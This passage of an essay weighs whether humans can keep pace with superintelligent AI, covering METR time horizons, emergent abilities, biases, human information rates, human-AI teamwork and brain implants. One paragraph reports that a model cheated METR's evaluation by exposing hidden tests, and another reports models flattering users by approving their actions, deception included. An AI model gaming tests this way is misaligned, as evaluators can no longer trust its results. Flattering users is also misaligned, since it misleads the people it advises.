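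METR also warns, in a passage Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, that few of its tasks penalize mistakes. A programmer can usually undo a mistake made in a test, but not the deletion of a customer's only copy of a file. The simple formula fits work with irreversible mistakes better, so an agent may be less capable at that work than its horizon suggests.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

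Results from real work are also lower. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's own figures for research tasks its staff assign to agents. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. That seems right about what AI can do now, but the figures are less useful for measuring progress, because OpenAI's staff may have given the agents harder work as the models improved.

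### When smooth progress looks like a jump

The pⁿ formula also helps explain a dispute about sudden gains in AI. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected examples of "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones have. In arithmetic, for instance, scores in a series of models stayed close to zero as the models grew, then rose sharply. This looked like evidence that more computing power can move a mind past a threshold.

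Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a mark only if they are all correct. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 0.1%. At 90% per digit it will score 35%, and at 99%, 90%. The model may improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic largely disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

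This is strong evidence that a sudden rise in scores doesn't have to come from a sudden change inside the model. But calling the rise a "mirage" is too strong if someone needs the whole answer to be right. A bank can't use an account number with only nine of its ten digits correct, so a smooth gain in accuracy can still take a model abruptly from useless to useful.

Scoring does not explain every sudden jump in skill. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their general error at predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random starting points. Around the size where a skill seemed to appear, only some of the models learned it, and larger models were more likely to. A single model can therefore make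 a real jump while the chance of a jump rises smoothly with size.

Most researchers would now probably accept that some of the jumps come from how models are scored and that others reflect real changes in what models learn. Neither kind shows that general intelligence has a threshold, since each jump concerns a particular skill. Both kinds are consistent with the middle position, in which gradual improvement can carry a mind over a threshold.

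### Do intelligent people have fewer biases?

A more intelligent mind would not automatically be less biased. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2008) compared students' scores on a university entrance test with their susceptibility to well-known biases, and found that the two were often unrelated. Students with high scores were about as likely as others to be swayed by how a question was worded, or to continue with a bad plan because they had already paid for it.

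In one study, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high test scores were no less inclined to favour their own country.

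Intelligence did help with some biases, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. Stanovich argues that people have to notice that their first answer needs correcting before they can use their intelligence to correct it. People in the car study had no hint of this, because each saw only one version. For rational thinking as a whole, the link with intelligence was stronger. Scores on a broad test that he and his colleagues later developed had a correlation of about 0.7 with cognitive ability. So an intelligent mind would probably avoid many biases, but it could keep some of the most damaging ones.

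Training can reduce errors a little. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a four-year series of tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events. Some took a course of less than an hour on avoiding common biases, which included advice to look up how often similar events had happened before. Their forecasts were 6 to 11% more accurate than those of people without training, measured by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. That is a good result for such a short course, and longer training might do more, but the improvement is far smaller than the gap between humans and apes.

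Ville Satopää and colleagues (2021) found that much of the improvement from the training came from reducing random scatter in the forecasts, although the training's designers had meant it to reduce bias. The tournaments are therefore better evidence for the value of avoiding slips than for that of removing biases.

### Biases that save effort

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) argue that many biases are sensible for a mind with limited time and memory. Their best example is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. In a 1970s experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African. The typical guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

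Suppose someone's first guess is off by 100. Each round of thinking halves the remaining error, but is worth the effort only if it removes more than 5 units. The first four rounds remove 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so all are worthwhile. A fifth would remove only about 3, so the person sensibly stops with an error of 6.25. That error is always on the side of the first guess, which makes it a bias. If each round took a thousandth of the effort, the same person would go through 14 rounds and the error would shrink to about 0.006, so speed would nearly eliminate the bias without any special training.

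One objection is that almost any bias can look sensible if a theorist can choose how much errors and time matter. Lieder and his colleagues answered this with experiments in which they set the penalties for both themselves. People adjusted further from the starting point when errors were penalized more heavily and less far when time was, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence about anchoring, but the preference for an American car is harder to explain as a way to save effort. Extra speed would help a mind that stops thinking too soon, but it might not help one that never notices a reason to think again, or one that uses the extra time to find better arguments for what it already believes.

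### AI models have biases too

Language models think fast and know more facts than any person, but they still have biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to several models and to people. The models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when someone asked the same question the other way round. The researchers found signs that these biases come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

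Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, and people tend to like being told they are right.

Different models also share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that, in one large set of results, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A majority vote among models is therefore less reliable than it would be if they erred independently, and a vote among copies of one model may be even less reliable.

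METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by including code that would reveal the hidden tests in some intermediate submissions. This was not a random slip either, since the model was exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. More speed would not correct that tendency, and could give the model time to find more loopholes.

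## Can people match these advantages with tools, teams and teaching?

People can hire a proofreader to catch their mistakes and keep a notebook to help them remember things. Supporters of the threshold view argue that people can acquire the other advantages of a larger or faster mind in similar ways. If they are right, the practical gap between people and a superintelligence might be small, because people could use the same equipment.

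### Better equipment or a better mind?

Deutsch made the broadest claim, that people can extend their speed and memory to match any other entity's. Patel doubted that anyone could do this easily.

Chollet's claim is more modest. In the 2026 post that Towell quotes, he calls machines' speed, memory and recall "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools".

Others object to the word "superintelligence" itself. They argue that an AI with a huge memory and great speed is better equipped than we are but has the same kind of intelligence, just as a crane can lift far more than a person but is still only lifting. They also think an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner, given enough time. They still think AI could be dangerous, because a machine with a badly chosen goal can do enormous damage at electronic speed before anyone notices.

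Even if the crane comparison is right, people without the equipment are at a practical disadvantage. A builder who loses a contract to a firm with a crane still needs a crane, even though cranes only lift. The practical question is therefore mostly how well people can use the equipment.

Towell thinks people can't make up for limited working memory with a notebook, because someone who reads it a few items at a time will miss patterns that span many items. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how thousands of its parts affect one another, and people had failed to predict it well for decades, even with supercomputers.

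AlphaFold found a pattern that people could not find by themselves. But people built AlphaFold and trained it on more than 100,000 protein structures that other people had worked out by experiment, so Chollet could count it as one more external tool. He and Towell would then agree about what people can do with AlphaFold and disagree only about whose achievement it is. Biologists have the predictions, but they can't follow how the program reached them.

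### Ten bits per second

How much a notebook helps also depends on how quickly its owner can get information out of it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements from laboratories, games and memory contests, and estimated that people take in information and act on it at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

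For example, an expert typist presses about ten keys per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
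| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects in half a second | 30 to 50 |

Zheng and Meister got the figure for cards by counting the possible orders of a pack, about 2²²⁶. Someone who memorises the order has therefore taken in about 226 bits, and the record holder did it in 12.74 seconds.

Perception seems to limit people's speed about as much as their fingers do. The champion who solved the cube blindfolded spent 5.5 seconds looking at it and only slightly longer turning it. Meister told The Transmitter that perception runs at about the same rate as movement.

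The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raised a better objection. They argued that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the nervous system (reported in Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). For example, people stay upright on a rocking boat by making many small corrections without deciding to. However, Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument for the limit was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

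The exact number depends on what one counts. Zheng and Meister list speech at 39 bits per second and listening to English at 13, because the first figure counts information in syllables and the second in letters. This difference matters little, since the eyes take in more than a billion bits per second.

A low rate also doesn't mean shallow thinking. A grandmaster who spends ten minutes choosing among 35 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, yet the move may be brilliant. The estimate measures how fast information gets into and out of a thinking person, not how much work the brain does in between.

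A mind that works through a notebook, though, is limited by how fast it can read and write. The earlier example of multiplying matrices with a small fast memory allowed three seconds to look up each number. At 10 bits per second, that is just enough time to take in a nine-digit number, so the example was fair to people. An ordinary laptop reads its memory at hundreds of billions of bits per second.

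Libraries have the same drawback. The models in the Erdős benchmark could search 476,000 mathematics papers. At 238 words per minute, the average reading speed for non-fiction, a person working full time would need about 130 years to read them all once, assuming 8,000 words per paper. Mathematics takes much longer to read than average non-fiction, and a person can read a proof without learning it.

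People follow only one line of thought at a time, and more notebooks don't change that. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, and that a party guest can follow only one conversation at a time.

### Working with an AI

A person doesn't have to read everything if an AI can read it and pass on what matters. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined how well such partnerships work by combining 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary.

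People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but overall they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one of these studies show the pattern:

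| Share of correct answers | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling bird species apart | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who could barely spot a fake review had no good way to decide when to overrule the AI, and they would have scored four points higher by always accepting its answer.

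Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. The analysis also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where a partnership might be most valuable. It therefore shows that the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises and a person decides, often wastes the AI's advantage, but it doesn't rule out that people and AI could work well together in other ways.

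The results for newer AI are similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures may contain errors. Combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though other features of those experiments could explain this.

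In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a chess match in which each could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and programs. Their opponents included grandmasters with computers of their own. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with a program could matter more than the strength of either the player or the program.

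At that time, a strong player could still see when a program had misjudged a position. Programs are now so much stronger that someone who overrules one during a game usually picks a worse move. In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use any program they like. Nearly all of its top-level games end in draws, so it is hard to tell whether the people still contribute anything.

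This fits the pattern in the experiments, where a person and a machine together do better than either alone while the person can still correct the machine. That period can end quickly. After that, the person can still get the machine's results by following all its recommendations, but so could anyone else.

### Learning from a machine

A person who learned what the machine has learned would be able to correct it again. Lisa Schut and co-authors tried to make this possible with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that corresponded to chess ideas, and chose ideas that seemed to be missing from human games. They also tested whether another neural network could learn each idea from examples. Most ideas failed, and the researchers dropped them.

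Four top grandmasters then took part in a study. They solved positions that illustrated the ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones, although by very different amounts.

This gives Egan and Deutsch some support, because it suggests that people can learn ideas that only a machine had found. But the study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have come from practice or easier positions. More importantly, the researchers had already removed the ideas that were hard to teach, so their result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it can't show how much.

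Go provides a much larger test. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had been fairly steady for decades, then rose after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years. The study was observational, so other changes in how players trained may have contributed, but the timing makes Go programs the most likely cause.

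Teaching therefore still works for Go players. If it had stopped working, that would have been evidence of cognitive closure. But even after years of studying with top programs, the best professionals usually still need a head start of about two stones to have a chance against one. Teaching has passed on some of the programs' knowledge, but much less of their ability to calculate.

Teaching is also slower than copying what one AI model has learned to another. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in information as fast as a card-memory champion for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Each generation also has to start learning from nothing.

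### Checking the work

People who can't learn to do what a machine does might still be able to check its work. In a July 2026 study of 802 software developers, He and co-authors found that output roughly doubled when the developers worked with AI. But the higher output doesn't give anyone more time to review the code.

Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and can review 110. If it starts writing 200, the backlog of unreviewed changes will grow by 90 a week, and after ten weeks the reviewers will be more than eight weeks behind. They can keep up only by giving each change about half as much attention.

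In extreme cases, human review would cancel most of the gain in speed. Reviewers tend to miss more mistakes when they read faster than about 400 lines an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 167 working days to review the code that AI ported for Bun in 11 days. A second AI could review it much faster, but different models often make the same mistakes.

However, checking can take far less work than doing. The clerk who multiplies two 50-digit numbers by hand can test the answer as follows:

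1. Split each number into groups of three digits, starting from the right, and add the groups together. If the total has more than three digits, do the same again.
2. Multiply the two totals and reduce the result in the same way.
3. Reduce the long answer in the same way. If the clerk made no mistakes, the two results match.
4. Repeat the test, but alternately add and subtract the groups, and keep each result within range by adding or subtracting 1,001.

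Both tests together take fewer than 500 single-digit steps, compared with about 5,000 for the multiplication. A random wrong answer would pass both only about one time in a million. A clerk could therefore check a faster, more careless colleague's work with a tenth of the effort of redoing it.

Proof-checking programs do something similar for mathematics, though fewer than half of the main results OpenAI published in October 2026 came with a proof that such a program could check. Towell worries that people who use one tool to check another must also trust the tool that does the checking. The chain of tools has to end with something a person understands. In mathematics it can end quite soon, because the central part of a proof checker is a fairly small program that experts can read. People then only need to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant.

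Most important decisions, such as whether to adopt a business plan or pass a law, have no such test for mistakes. A reviewer has to understand enough of the reasoning to judge it, so the limits on human memory and speed apply again.

### Would a person with an implant still count?

Deutsch's answer to all these problems is to connect the equipment directly to the brain. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly for this reason, saying that people can't communicate fast enough through their fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. They think people feel they have many thoughts at once because they could have any one of them next.

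Existing brain-computer interfaces are slower than hands and voices. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people pointed at targets at less than 0.5 bits per second with a device worn on the head, which needs no surgery, compared with about 5 or 6 with a mouse. Implants do better. One let a paralysed person write 90 characters a minute by imagining the movements of handwriting, which is very valuable to someone who can't move but is only about 1.5 bits per second.

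Future implants will probably be much faster, so the important question is what limits them in principle. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes how many brain signals an implant can record, how much a computer can work out from them, and how much the person means to say. More electrodes let the implant record more signals and often let the computer work out more from them. But an implant may detect a word that the person considered and rejected, and the person still has to decide which words to send.

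Jiang expects real gains at first and smaller ones later. One reason is that mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their main rhythms run at similar frequencies, perhaps because every brain has to match its timing to muscles. But Jiang accepts that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. People might have a faster stream of thought that no one has measured, so Zheng and Meister's prediction about Musk is reasonable but unproven.

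Besides carrying messages, an implant might enlarge working memory, say from four items to four hundred, with the extra items feeling like the person's own thoughts. One commenter on Deutsch's book accepted that a future self with hardware like this might come to understand anything, but thought that this future self could not go back in time and explain it all to the present one.

That is a good reason to separate "humans can understand this," which is about people as they are, from "humans can become something that understands this," which is about what engineers could turn them into. A caterpillar can fly only in the sense that it can become something that flies. The second claim also isn't special to humans, since Deutsch thinks that engineers could give an ape a human intellect by changing its neurons.

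There is no exact point where an extended person stops being the human in the original claim, but a useful test is to switch the implant off. If the person can still explain and use the idea, the implant worked like a teacher. Otherwise, the person had the idea only while the implant was on, just as the physicists in a country without computers would lose their climate models.

Even a person who passed this test could in practice fall behind an AI, which would have no neurons to limit its speed. By Amdahl's law, if 1% of the person's work still had to pass through neurons at ordinary speed, even a perfect implant could make the whole mind at most 100 times faster.

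### Groups as larger minds

Even without implants, people can be part of groups that know more than any one person could. A large company, a government or the whole of science also works on thousands of problems at once and survives the death of its members. Some people conclude that humanity has lived with superhuman minds for centuries, and that a superintelligence would just be another one.

Groups achieve more than their members could alone, but a group can still lose to one better player. In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move and voted on it. He would have easily beaten almost any of them individually, but he needed 62 moves and a very hard fight to beat them together. The group included some strong young players whose analysis the others could follow, so good ideas from a few people improved the whole group's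 play.

A group often fails to combine what its members know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups to choose among candidates for a student office. When every member had all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers split the same information so that each member knew only some of the best candidate's strengths, most groups chose someone else, because they mainly discussed the facts that everyone had. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies and found that groups were about eight times less likely to find the best option when the crucial facts were spread among members.

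This matters for the four notes that suggest a discovery only when someone considers them together. If four researchers each have one note, the group has all the information it needs, but no one can see the connection. One mind that had read all four would have a much better chance of seeing it.

Talking more would help, but it soon takes up everyone's time. In a group of 100 people, an hour a week with each colleague would take each person 99 hours. Organisations avoid this with managers, meetings and summaries, which save time by leaving things out. Copies of an AI model could exchange far more text than people can read, and they would start with the same knowledge. But they would also share blind spots, whereas a varied group of people may not.

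Groups make up for limited long-term memory much better than for limited working memory. They also can't speed up a chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before. Fifty thousand people could examine thousands of chess positions at once, but they couldn't finish such a chain in an afternoon if it would take one person a year.

### Short questions with short answers

A person gets most of a tool's advantage when the question and answer are short and the work between them is long. Two 50-digit numbers together contain about 330 bits, and so does their product. At 10 bits per second, someone could enter the numbers into a laptop in 33 seconds and read the answer in another 33, instead of spending more than four hours on the multiplication. The person needs to understand what multiplication is, but not follow the steps.

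Storage, calculation and searches with a clear goal all fit this description. So does correcting slips, if there is an easy test like the clerk's. In these areas Chollet is mostly right, and a person with a good computer is already far ahead of any unaided mind.

People gain little of the advantage when they have to take part in the work themselves. Someone looking for an unknown connection among a thousand notes can't ask a short question, because they don't yet know what to ask. A negotiator whose opponent thinks a thousand times faster could let an equally fast AI reply, but would then rely on judgements they had no time to check.

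People can avoid many of these limits by handing the whole task to a machine, and they may get excellent results, as biologists do from AlphaFold. But this does not make their own minds any larger or faster, and they depend on the machine to do the thinking.
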